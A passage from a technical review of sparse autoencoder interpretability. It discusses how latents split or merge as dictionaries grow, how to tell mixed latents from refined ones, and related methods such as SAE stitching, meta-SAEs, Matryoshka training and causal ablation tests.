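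$$\cos_T(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{t\in T} a_t b_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{t\in T} a_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t\in T} b_t^2}}$$

They calculate this once over the tokens that activate A and once over the tokens that activate B, and call the larger value the masked cosine similarity. They link two latents if this similarity exceeds about 0.4, a threshold they chose to keep the graph of links small enough to draw while still showing much of the splitting.

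The masking matters because successors are usually narrower than the original. Suppose a latent for punctuation is active at strength 1 on 1,000 tokens, and a comma latent in a larger dictionary is active at strength 1 on 100 of them. Their similarity is only 0.32 over the punctuation latent's tokens but 1 over the comma latent's tokens, so the masked measure links them. But it also links the comma latent to any other latent that is steadily active on commas, whether or not they have anything else in common.

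*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares decoder directions instead. This takes less computation because it requires no text, and it reflects what each latent adds to the reconstruction. The two methods mostly agree on close matches. In a pair of GPT-2 small dictionaries, decoder similarities above 0.5 accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity. The paper counts two latents as a match when their decoder cosine similarity exceeds 0.7 in GPT-2 small or 0.4 in Gemma Scope.

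Comparing decoder directions can miss a mixed latent's second meaning. An equal blend of two perpendicular concepts has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just above the GPT-2 threshold. An equal blend of three has a cosine of 0.58, which is below it. If latent 812's decoder direction has a weight of 0.95 on sailing and 0.31 on surgery, a pure sailing latent in the larger dictionary would match it easily, but a pure surgery latent's cosine with it would be below both thresholds. The surgery latent would look new, and latent 812 would seem to have carried over unchanged.

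### Why the matches don't form a tree

Bricken and colleagues followed three latents for technical writing from their 512-latent dictionary into larger ones. They found that latents at one size can both split and merge to form the latents at the next, so the links between dictionaries do not form a simple tree.

For example, a small dictionary might have one latent for the word "the" and another for physics text. If a larger dictionary has a latent for "the" in physics text, both of the small dictionary's latents are active wherever it is active, so it has two predecessors.

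Leask and colleagues illustrate why this happens with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent them with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary because a single latent can then reconstruct a blue square, as with the Portuguese football reports. Each of the original six latents seems to have divided into three, although "blue" and "square" were not mixed.

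Tools that display splitting also have this problem. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) draw trees of latents across several dictionary sizes. They calculate activation similarity only over the successor's tokens, scale it by the ratio of the two latents' maximum activations, and use a threshold of 0.6. If a latent has several predecessors, they show only the closest one. They acknowledge that this hides part of the structure. As a result, a reader could easily mistake a merger for a division.

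### Three latents that divided

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data with letters, digits and a few symbols. In the 512-latent dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, one latent was active on all tokens of base64 strings. In their 4,096-latent dictionary, three latents together covered the same tokens. One was active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. These two predicted largely the same next tokens, except that the digit latent predicted digits much less strongly. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit.

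The third latent seemed to follow no rule at first. The clue was its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its strongest examples contained stretches that decode to ordinary ASCII text, and those of the other two latents did not. All three latents therefore refine a single concept, but a reader who hadn't found the third one's rule might have called it noise or a second meaning.

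The second case is probably closer to a mixture, although it looks cleaner. In small dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many latents that each respond strongly to every instance of one token. One responds to " P" at the start of a word, as in " Pattern", which the tokenizer splits into " P" and "attern". These latents puzzled them because the model can learn which tokens usually follow " P" without using the neurons they were studying. In larger dictionaries they found many latents for " P", each active in different contexts and with different effects on the model's predictions. They concluded that the model has no single feature for " P", and that the small dictionary had merged many features it could not separate.

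The original " P" latent would pass most of the tests in the earlier sections. Every activating example, weak or strong, contains the same token, and the label "the token P" perfectly predicts where the latent activates in new text. Whether it counts as one concept or several depends on whether we list tokens or the things the model predicts from them. Bricken and colleagues found the latents that replaced it in the larger dictionary by reading examples, not through the similarity measure, so automatic matching might not have revealed the division.

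Templeton and colleagues report a case in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. A San Francisco latent in their dictionary of about 1 million latents split into two in their 4-million-latent dictionary and eleven in their 34-million-latent dictionary. The new latents had decoder directions close to the original's, and each represented something more specific. Since "San Francisco" still describes all of them, the original was broad or faceted, not mixed.

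The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents in the same region, but even the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seemed unrelated. The smallest dictionary may have missed this concept, or several of its latents may each have contained a little of it. Comparing decoder directions cannot easily distinguish these possibilities, for the same reason that it would miss latent 812's surgical component.

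### Almost any latent divides

The main objection to using division as a test is that almost any latent will divide if the dictionary grows enough. The reason follows from the loss. Suppose a latent covers two equally common variants that never share a token, with directions of length 1 and cosine *c*. As calculated earlier, a latent halfway between them captures a share (1 + *c*)/2 of the variance. Two separate latents capture all of it, so dividing the latent recovers

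$$1 - \frac{1+c}{2} = \frac{1-c}{2}$$

A single latent leaves 10% of the variance unexplained for two variants of one concept with cosine similarity *c* = 0.8, and 50% for two perpendicular concepts. Dividing the latent reduces the error in both cases, so a single concept will divide whenever its examples differ in some way and the dictionary has a spare latent.

The formula suggests that mixed latents should divide sooner, but the total reduction in error also depends on how often and how strongly the latent activates. If the single concept is ten times as common as the mixture and equally strong, dividing its latent removes twice as much error, so that latent would probably divide first. An early division is informative only when compared with latents of similar frequency and strength.

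The San Francisco latent fits this pattern. Many latents in the larger dictionaries never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. Without them, the dictionaries had about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million latents. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the number of San Francisco latents rose from one to eleven, while the number of latents that activated on the sample rose about twelvefold. This is what one would expect if the dictionary simply described everything in more detail as it grew, though one hand-picked case can't establish a rule.

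A latent that stays whole in a larger dictionary may still be mixed, because a concept gets its own latent only if the dictionary is large enough. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents dedicated to particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary was more likely than not to have one once the concept's frequency in the training data reached roughly one over the number of working latents. By this estimate, a second meaning that occurs once in 100 million tokens would need a dictionary with about 100 million working latents to get its own latent. A latent that contains this meaning could stay whole in several larger dictionaries if they were all below that size.

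### Telling a mixture from a refinement

Division alone is weak evidence that the latent was mixed, so the investigator has to compare the successors with one another. She can look at their directions, their effects on the model's predictions, and their meanings.

Successors that refine one concept should have partly overlapping directions. Suppose the model represents Alcatraz as "San Francisco" plus something specific to the prison, and the Presidio as "San Francisco" plus something specific to the park. If these components are perpendicular and equally long, the two successors have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Pure sailing and surgery latents would have a cosine similarity near 0. The comparison needs a baseline, such as the cosine similarities between random pairs of latents in the same dictionary, because unrelated directions also overlap a little.

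The effects are harder to compare. In a one-layer model, where these effects are proportional to activation, an investigator could correlate two successors' effects on the scores of all possible next tokens, but this can mislead. Bricken and colleagues compared latents from their two language models with different random starting points. One pair responded to "pone", an abbreviation for a journal, and predicted the full stop that follows it in citations. The activations correlated at 0.98, but the effects on token scores correlated negatively, because only the full stop mattered and the effects on thousands of tokens that were never plausible there were noise. Agreement improved when they counted only the effect on the token that actually came next. Successors are usually active on different tokens, so the investigator would compare which plausible continuations each one makes more likely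 in its own contexts.

The third comparison is whether one description covers all the successors. As with "underwater", the description needs to be tested on new cases. The original latent provides them, because the successors rarely cover every token on which it was active. If "San Francisco" is the right description, it should also predict the original's activations on a landmark that has no latent of its own.

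| Original latent | Successors' directions | Successors' predictions | One description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | Close together | Nearly the same | "Base64 text" |
| " P" | Found by reading, not by similarity | Different | "The token P", which fits the inputs but not the predictions |
| San Francisco | Close together | Not compared | "San Francisco" |
| Sailing and surgery (invented) | About perpendicular | Different | None |

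A comment on the forum post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann, Leask and colleagues, 2024), which led to the work by Leask and colleagues, suggests also testing how often the successors are active together. If they often are, they may combine to describe a range of meanings, as red, green and blue combine to describe a range of colours. If they almost never are, they are alternatives. The commenter proposed trying this on the days of the week, which some models seem to arrange in a circle. A single latent for all seven days might first divide into three that span the plane of the circle, then into seven alternatives, one for each day.

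Counting how often two meanings appear in the same document could help identify a mixture. "Monday" and "Thursday" often share a page, while sailing and surgery share a page no more often than expected by chance. Counting shared tokens wouldn't identify a mixture directly, because the meanings in both pairs rarely share a token.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues developed a more systematic comparison called SAE stitching. They add a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the latent probably duplicates information the smaller dictionary already had, and they call it a reconstruction latent, since it can replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary.

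Testing every combination would take too long, so they sort latents by the decoder cosine thresholds above. They applied the method to eight GPT-2 small dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and to two Gemma Scope dictionaries. The original post gives the results of adding each latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one:

| Highest cosine with any latent in the smaller dictionary | Error falls | Error rises |
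|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less (novel) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 |

The threshold works well for novel latents, 96% of which reduced the error. It works less well for reconstruction latents, which are supposed to be duplicates, because 32% of them also reduced the error. A new latent that represents part of an old one more accurately could plausibly have this effect, so the reconstruction group probably contains more than copies.

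One of the novel latents responds to "make sure". The most similar latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On text where the latent is active, both dictionaries have higher reconstruction error than on other text, but the increase is about twice as large for the smaller one (0.59 against 0.29). Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, which closed about half of the gap between the two dictionaries.

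Across its dictionaries, the post estimates that about 35% of a larger dictionary's latents are novel and 65% are copies or split versions of latents in the smaller one. Retraining explains little of the mismatch, since 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size.

Stitching also gives a clue about why latents divide. Leask and colleagues swapped groups of old latents for their matches in the larger dictionary. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents, but generally increased the error. If the old latents had been mixtures of concepts that never share a token, one would expect the error to fall and the number of active latents to stay the same, because a sailing token would activate one latent before the swap and one better-fitting latent after it. The colour-and-shape example does predict a drop in active latents,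 because one combined latent activates in place of two.

This suggests that most of the divisions in these dictionaries combined clean concepts instead of separating mixed ones, but the evidence is indirect. The error could also rise because the remaining latents were trained alongside the old latents, not the new ones. And if a mixed latent's second meaning has a weight as small as 0.31, the method would count the larger dictionary's latent for that meaning as novel and never include it in a swap.

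### Dividing the directions themselves

Leask and colleagues also tested whether latents in a large dictionary break down into simpler parts. They trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first, so each latent provided one training example. The meta-SAE represents each direction as a sum of a few meta-latents.

Leask and colleagues used a GPT-2 small dictionary with 49,152 latents and a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities. The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of a dictionary about the size of the meta-SAE, trained on ordinary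 activations. When they replaced the meta-latents' directions with the nearest latents from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction was only slightly worse.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. If both the latents and the meta-latents were random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the best four meta-latents for each latent would explain roughly 5%. Training the meta-SAE would raise this figure, but probably not to 55%, so the decoder directions share structure. Some of that structure may just be redundancy, since a single meta-latent could cover twenty near-copies of one latent.

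Leask and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to choose the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time on 1,000 random latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test was easier because the four wrong options were random latents and because each meta-latent's description came from all the latents that activated it, including the one being tested.

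These results show that a latent can be monosemantic without being atomic, that is, even if it can be divided into simpler parts. A latent for Einstein is "scientist *and* German *and* famous", which all apply to one person, while a mixed latent is "sailing *or* surgery". Both decoder directions are sums of simpler ones, so a meta-SAE, which is trained only on decoder directions, can't distinguish the two cases. We can distinguish them by their activating examples, because nearly every example of the Einstein latent should involve all its components, while each example of the mixed latent should involve only one.

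Meta-latents could still help find a shared description. In preliminary work by some of the same researchers, a latent for the word "talk" divided when the dictionary grew from 24,576 to 49,152 latents. The successors they describe all had a meta-latent for speaking, and most also had another, such as one for verbs used as nouns. A mixed latent's successors should have no meta-latent in common. However, the researchers had also trained this meta-SAE on the smaller dictionaries, including the original "talk" latent, which made a shared meta-latent more likely.

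### Keeping the general latent

When a latent divides in an ordinary dictionary, the general version often disappears or, because of absorption, survives with gaps. The investigator can then compare successors only with a latent from another autoencoder. The Matryoshka autoencoders of Bussmann and colleagues are designed to keep both in one dictionary. Training chooses several sizes *m*₁ < *m*₂ < …, and requires the first *m*₁ latents to reconstruct the activation vector alone, then the first *m*₂, and so on:

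$$\sum_{m} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2$$

Here **x̂**ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents only. Suppose a punctuation latent is in the first group and a comma latent is in a later one. If the comma latent absorbed the commas, the first reconstruction's error would rise, because it doesn't include the comma latent.

Bussmann and colleagues trained these autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents and inner dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. They compared them with an ordinary dictionary of the same size, also with 40 active latents per token on average:

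| | Ordinary dictionary | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first-letter tasks | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

In a separate comparison of dictionaries with up to 36,864 latents, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the directions of the largest ordinary dictionary and 42% in the Matryoshka one. Nested training therefore reduces how much latents share but doesn't eliminate it. Training with five nested sizes also takes about 50% longer.

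The improvement is less clear on models trained to play board games, where the properties of the board provide a list of true concepts. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered these concepts about as well as other designs when few latents were active, and slightly worse when many were. Bussmann and colleagues give this result less weight because the chess model is small.

A nested dictionary makes a division easier to inspect, because the general latent and its successors are active on the same tokens. But it can also make the test based on directions misleading. If the general latent supplies the "San Francisco" component, the Alcatraz and Presidio latents only need to add what is specific to them, and those additions may be perpendicular. The successors of a single concept would then look as unrelated as latents for sailing and surgery. The small inner dictionaries are also prone to hedging,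 so their general latents may contain extra concepts.

### Is there a final, undivided latent?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of "true features". These features would often form tight clusters, and a smaller dictionary would cover each cluster with fewer, less specific latents. On this view, latents should eventually stop dividing as the dictionary grows, and a small dictionary is a useful summary of the full set. An investigator could then determine whether a latent is mixed by using larger dictionaries until it stops dividing and checking whether the resulting latents belong to one cluster.

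Leask and colleagues argue that larger dictionaries are unlikely to reach a canonical set of units, which they define as unique, complete and atomic. The novel latents show that smaller dictionaries are incomplete, and the meta-SAEs show that the latents of larger ones are often not atomic. Enlarging a dictionary both adds missing concepts and combines existing ones, so no size seems to provide a complete list of simple parts. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two language models and no dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

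Nested training partly addresses this problem because general latents can survive as the dictionary grows, but researchers still have to choose the nested sizes. Bussmann and colleagues found that three groups gave results closer to an ordinary dictionary than five did. Ten groups reduced absorption slightly but lowered interpretability scores. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training does not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

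More recently, Zhang and colleagues showed that some concepts can't be isolated at any dictionary size. In a ReLU autoencoder, the inputs that activate every latent in a chosen set form a convex region, meaning the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. If an input outside the concept lies on the line between two inputs inside it, any set of latents that is active on both will also be active on the one in between. For example, if the activation vectors for "short" lie among those for other words starting with S, no set of latents can be active on all the other S words without also being active on "short". Zhang and colleagues conclude that splitting can reduce mixed meanings but doesn't always remove them, especially for concepts nested inside others.

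A dictionary also doesn't need a latent for every concept. With 1,000 latents, there are 500,500 ways to choose one or two, so pairs could in principle identify far more concepts than single latents. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York state would together identify New York City, even if neither ever divided to produce a latent for it.

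## Could a latent that looks mixed still do one job in the model?

A latent that looks mixed could still do one job, because it adds the same decoder direction to the reconstruction whichever example activates it. Only the size of the addition changes. Latent 812 therefore adds the same direction for a sentence about mooring lines as for one about stitches. Either the two sentences share something that a reader has missed, or the direction is a poor average of two unrelated things. In the second case, other latents or the reconstruction error must account for the difference between them.

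Suppose sailing and surgery have perpendicular directions **u** and **v** of length 1, and the latent's encoder and decoder directions both lie halfway between them. A sailing token with the activation vector 10**u** activates the latent at 7.1, so the latent adds 5**u** + 5**v**, even though the token has nothing to do with surgery. Correcting this requires adding 5**u** − 5**v**, and the correction for a surgical token with the vector 10**v** is the opposite, 5**v** − 5**u**. Latents can't have negative activations, so the dictionary would need two more latents, with opposite directions, to make both corrections.

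If latent 812 instead represents a cord pulled tight, its contribution is correct on both tokens. Other latents may add that the setting is a harbour on one token and an operating theatre on the other, but there is no error from latent 812 for them to correct.

### What the latent makes the model predict

Latent A/0/341, from the 512-latent dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, is most active on "the" but also activates on words such as "special" and "this". These tokens look like a mixture, but in mathematical text all three come before a noun phrase. The latent raises the scores of nouns such as "denominator" and adjectives such as "latter", so its one job is to predict noun phrases in mathematical writing. The " P" latent is the reverse case. Its activating tokens were identical, but its effects turned out to differ in a larger dictionary.

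Bricken and colleagues point out that every latent in their model can be described by what it does as well as by when it is active. Because the model has a single layer, an investigator can read a latent's effect almost directly from its decoder direction. They ask for both descriptions, and for the two to be consistent.

Describing a latent by its effects makes it easy to see a role that doesn't exist. Every latent shifts the model's predictions in some direction, even one that responds to Socrates and Los Angeles. The description of latent 341 is informative because noun phrases follow all of its tokens, so the shift is useful each time. The description can also be tested on new text, where the latent should activate on "each" or "corresponding" in a proof but not on "the" in a recipe.

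Latent 341 is still a compromise in a milder sense, because it covers three subjects with generic words such as "theorem" and "remainder". In the dictionary with 16,384 latents, Bricken and colleagues found more specialised versions. One for machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, one for abstract algebra does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation does so for "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". By the definitions used so far, latent 341 is broad or faceted.

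A unit can also have one job when its inputs have nothing in common. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and text with four equally common features, A, B, C and D, that never occur together. Each feature is followed by its own token. If the neuron activates only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A and otherwise assigns equal probability to three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron activates for both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the mixed neuron, whose job is to halve the number of possible next tokens. Bricken and colleagues make this argument about neurons, and they note that an autoencoder's squared-error loss doesn't create the same pressure. But a latent that copied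 such a neuron would correspond to a real unit of the model's computation.

### Latents that are active together

If other latents encode what distinguishes a latent's examples from one another, they should be active on the same tokens as that latent. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for latents that are active together in GPT-2 small, using dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 latents, and in Gemma-2-2B, using Gemma Scope.

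Clarke and colleagues count the tokens on which both latents in a pair are active, then divide by the number on which at least one is active. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, keeps very common latents from appearing linked to everything. If one latent is active on 1,000 tokens and another on only 100 of those tokens, the score is 0.1, even though the second is never active without the first. They then delete the weakest links until the largest connected group has at most 200 latents, which leaves many latents alone. For the remaining groups, they collect text that activates the members and plot the members' activations in a few dimensions to see what varies.

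One group of latents in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. A central latent is always active, and the others act as modifiers, including one for "some of" and one for "all of". The "some" latent is stronger than the "all" latent on "many of" and weaker on "almost all of". The central latent means little without the modifiers, but it isn't mixed, because one description covers all its examples.

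In another group, one latent's examples are misleading. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, seven latents each respond to one day of the week. An eighth has examples that are mostly "Tuesday", so it looks like a duplicate of the Tuesday latent. Plotting it with the others shows that it is active on any day written without a space in front. On "Friday" without the space, the Friday latent and the eighth latent are about equally active. Someone who took the eighth for a Tuesday latent and found Fridays among its weaker examples might have called it noisy or mixed.

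Other groups of latents respond to the same ambiguous word. Five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small respond to "how", and different ones dominate when it asks a question, expresses degree ("how difficult this is") or describes manner. On an unclear phrase such as "how I train you", the activation is split between latents for different uses. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this split represents the model's uncertainty. If so, when a latent activates weakly on the "wrong" sense of a word, the model may be giving some weight to the latent's usual sense.

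As the dictionary grows, latents are active together less often, and the groups become smaller and rarer. Clarke and colleagues suggest this is because a larger dictionary has room for a latent for each combination, as in the previous section's example of colours and shapes. They concede that the combinations in small dictionaries may therefore not be evidence of how the language model itself works. For ambiguous words, they can imagine the opposite trend, in which more senses get their own latents and those latents are active together.

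Clarke and colleagues test whether latents are independent by comparing how often each pair is active together with the product of the two latents' frequencies. If they were independent, two latents that are each active on 1% of tokens would both be active on about 205 of 2.048 million tokens. Many pairs coincide much less often than this calculation predicts, and some coincide more often, so latents are not statistically independent. Clarke and colleagues still conclude that most latents remain interpretable one at a time, even inside a group. They base this on reading groups they picked out by hand, and they found the Gemma groups harder to interpret.

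Comparing dictionaries of different sizes gives some evidence of how many latents are compromises. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained autoencoders on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of about 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. A latent that persists through five doublings is unlikely to exist only because the dictionary was small. The other 30% aren't necessarily averages of several meanings, because the paper also found general latents that became harder to recover as the dictionary grew and then easier again at larger sizes.

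### Latents that are active on much of the text

Some latents are active so often that their examples have no common subject. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies latents that activate on more than 10% of tokens, and in some cases on about half. Clustering their examples by text embedding would produce as many groups as the corpus has topics.

Sun and colleagues first tested whether dense latents are an artifact of training. They removed the directions of all the dense latents at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B from every activation vector and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer dense latents than the original. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect. The model's activations therefore contain something that is present on a large share of tokens, although the experiment can't show that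 each dense latent represents a single part of it.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A dictionary without negative activations needs two latents to represent both ends of an axis, so two latents that seem puzzling and unrelated may represent opposite ends of one quantity.

Sun and colleagues then found jobs for some of them:

- **Position.** Some latents track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text.
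- **First letters.** In layer 25, latent 15287 is active on 16% of tokens. Of the 100 next tokens it affects most, 98 begin with R. Its examples have no subject in common because almost any sentence can lead to a word in R.
- **Confidence.** One pair is strongly correlated with the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly they are spread over possible next tokens. The tokens that latents of this kind promote make no sense. Removing the pair's direction lowers the entropy, and most of this effect disappears if the final rescaling of the activation vector is held fixed.

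The latents that Sun and colleagues call context-binding are the hardest cases for anyone counting meanings. Latents 7541 and 2009 in layer 12, for example, form an opposite pair. In one text, the first seems to follow facts about a casino and the second the search for a buyer, while in another the two seem to follow healthcare and a press conference. Judged by subject, each latent looks very mixed. Sun and colleagues propose that the pair works like a register that marks which of the text's current topics is active.

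Sun and colleagues tested this by pushing the model's activations towards one latent of a pair and asking a language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs, which they selected because they responded best, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 53% to 80% unclear when they came from other texts. The effect on the model therefore depends on the text, as expected if the latents act as registers. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these latents stand for some abstract property that nobody has described.

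They explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some of the rest are noisy combinations of sparse features. If so, the poor-average reading would be right for those latents.

### One concept spread over several latents

Years, temperatures and colours vary continuously, and a model may represent such a concept as a curve or surface in activation space, called a manifold, instead of a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a dictionary of straight directions can cover a manifold. In capture, a few latents are all active for every value, and their relative strengths give the position on the manifold. In shattering, each latent is active on a different part of the manifold. In dilution, more latents than the manifold needs overlap, and some are selective while others are not.

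Researchers trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found dilution, meaning that reconstructing a concept took many more latents than the number of dimensions it occupies. For the concept of calendar years, most autoencoders had latents that follow the last digit and peak every ten years, alongside others that follow the decade. The activating examples of a last-digit latent might include 1914, 1984 and 2004, in texts about a war, a novel and an election. Clustering these texts would find three subjects, but the latent has a single job, tracking the last digit, and the decade latents represent the rest of the year.

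Latents that take turns are harder to find than the companions of the "of" latent because they are rarely active together, so a search for joint activity would miss them. Bhalla and colleagues fit the Ising model from physics to the pattern of which latents are on and off. The model estimates a coupling for every pair, accounting for how often each latent is active and for its links to all the others. A strong positive coupling means that two latents tend to be active together, and a strong negative one means that they tend not to be. Both count as evidence that the latents belong to the same concept.

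On nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature, these couplings sorted the latents into the right concepts, while the similarity of decoder directions did not. The test is small, but it weakens one of the previous section's checks on a divided latent, since successors with perpendicular decoder directions may still be parts of one concept. The method also recovered temperature, colours and political bias from a full dictionary without being given target concepts, and it found an unexpected scale of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call it a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the couplings.

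### Tests that use the model's internals

The methods so far start from examples or patterns of activity. If an investigator has already sorted latent 812's examples into a sailing cluster and a surgery cluster, they can run three further tests of how the model handles them.

| Test | If 812 stands for a cord pulled tight | If 812 mixes sailing and surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the latent separately on each cluster | Words about tightening lose support in both | Different words lose support in each |
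| Compare the clusters' average activation vectors | A shared component, with unrelated remainders | No shared component beyond the blend, with opposite remainders |
| Trace which lower-layer units activated the latent | Largely the same units | Different units |

For the first test, she runs the rest of the model twice on each example, once with the full reconstruction and once with latent 812 set to zero, and records how the scores of possible next tokens change. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) use this procedure in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* on latents from three kinds of autoencoder in Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents. They compare against the reconstruction instead of the original activation to keep the autoencoder's error out of the result.

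Hoang and colleagues' basic measure is the average cosine similarity between the changes in every pair of contexts. If latent 812 had ten sailing and ten surgical contexts, with identical changes within each group and perpendicular changes between groups, the average would be 0.47. They also check for this case directly, by testing whether the changes fall into a few groups that are each more consistent than the whole set. This groups the effects, whereas the investigator's test groups a latent's activating examples, and nobody appears to have published that test. Haider and colleagues instead divided activations by strength and erased many latents at once.

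Hoang and colleagues found that few latents have the same effect everywhere. This doesn't rule out latents with one job, because a latent's decoder direction is fixed and the variation arises in later layers, which can use the same addition differently in different contexts. Zhang and Wang likewise treat a latent's causal role as depending partly on how later layers use it.

Some of the variation is also expected from a latent that does one job. In one of the tasks, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word pattern and copy the word that came next. A latent that helps with copying will support "enlarged" in one prompt and another word in the next. Hoang and colleagues call such latents pointer-like, and contrast them with value-like latents, which are tied to fixed information such as the country a city is in. The pointer-like latents had mostly scattered effects. The value-like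 ones more often had orderly effects, but usually in several directions.

In a task where the model had to learn labels for arbitrary words from the prompt, setting nine of the pointer-like latents in one autoencoder to zero cut accuracy from 100% to 18%. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 94% on average. Scattered effects are therefore poor evidence of mixed meanings. A fairer test would describe each effect relative to its context, for example as support for whichever word the prompt says to copy, and check whether one such rule fits both clusters.

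The second test compares the average activation vector of each cluster. The calculation at the start of this section suggests that if the latent blends two concepts, subtracting its own contribution from each average should leave remainders that point in opposite directions. This holds for unequal blends too, because in that simplified case both remainders are perpendicular to the decoder direction and lie in the same plane, which contains only one such line. If the examples share a role, the remainders should be unrelated. Real averages also contain everything else that sailing texts have in common, so she should first subtract the average of similar texts that don't activate the latent. If every sailing text she can find activates it, she has no texts to use for this comparison, which is itself evidence against the cord explanation.

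The opposite remainders could still mislead her if the model places the two settings at either end of one axis. O'Mahony and colleagues turned clusters of a vision neuron's images into directions in activation space, but they studied neurons rather than latents. The closest result on a language model uses known concepts rather than one latent's examples. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations in small steps from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", and the model's predictions changed smoothly along the way. If the predictions changed abruptly between latent 812's two averages, that would suggest that nothing meaningful lies between them.

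The third test asks what activated the latent. *PURE* (Dreyer and colleagues) does this for neurons in ResNet image classifiers. For each of the 100 images that activate neuron *k* most, it gives every neuron *j* in the layer below a share of the credit:

$$R_j = A_j\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_j}$$

Here *A* is a neuron's activation, so a lower neuron gets credit if it is active and changing it would change neuron *k*. K-means then groups the images by these credits, and each group becomes a "virtual neuron". For one neuron, the groups were images of hairy dogs and images of mazes. A new image joins the group with the nearest centre.

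The method in *PURE* ignores features that appear in an image but don't affect the neuron. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, but its images also contain various aeroplanes and boats, so grouping them by all the activations in the layer exaggerates their differences. Across the neurons tested, the groups from *PURE* were more coherent than groups from activations, as measured by distances between image embeddings. This measure depends on how alike the images look, so it couldn't have detected a shared role among images that look different.

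*PURE* assumes that each meaning has its own circuit, but a single concept can have several. A latent for Monday might activate on the word itself in one text and on "the day after Sunday" in another, so grouping by cause would split it. The ablation test has the opposite weakness, because it can group together unrelated causes that have the same effect.

Applying the method to a sparse autoencoder also takes an extra step, because the layer directly below a latent is the activation vector **x**. The formula then reduces to **x** ⊙ **w**ᵢ, which is Foote's weighted embedding and depends on the choice of axes. To avoid that dependence, a researcher would have to trace the credit further back, to neurons in an earlier layer or to the latents of another autoencoder there. The tests in *PURE* cover only vision neurons. The nearest attempt on a language model is the grouping by internal components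 in *Circuit Insights*.

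## How often do latents thought to have one meaning turn out to be mixed?

The available figures, including PRISM's scores, the 412 intervals that Jermyn scored and the meta-SAE results, don't give a reliable rate. To measure it, researchers would have to draw a random sample of latents whose labels had passed the usual test, re-examine each one more thoroughly, and count those with unrelated meanings. The scores below instead measure how well a label predicts activations, how many latents several concepts share, or how alike a latent's examples are.

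Even the right study would need a correction for its own mistakes. Suppose the second examination detects a share *s* of the truly mixed latents and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. If it flags a share *q* of the sample, the true share of mixed latents is

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

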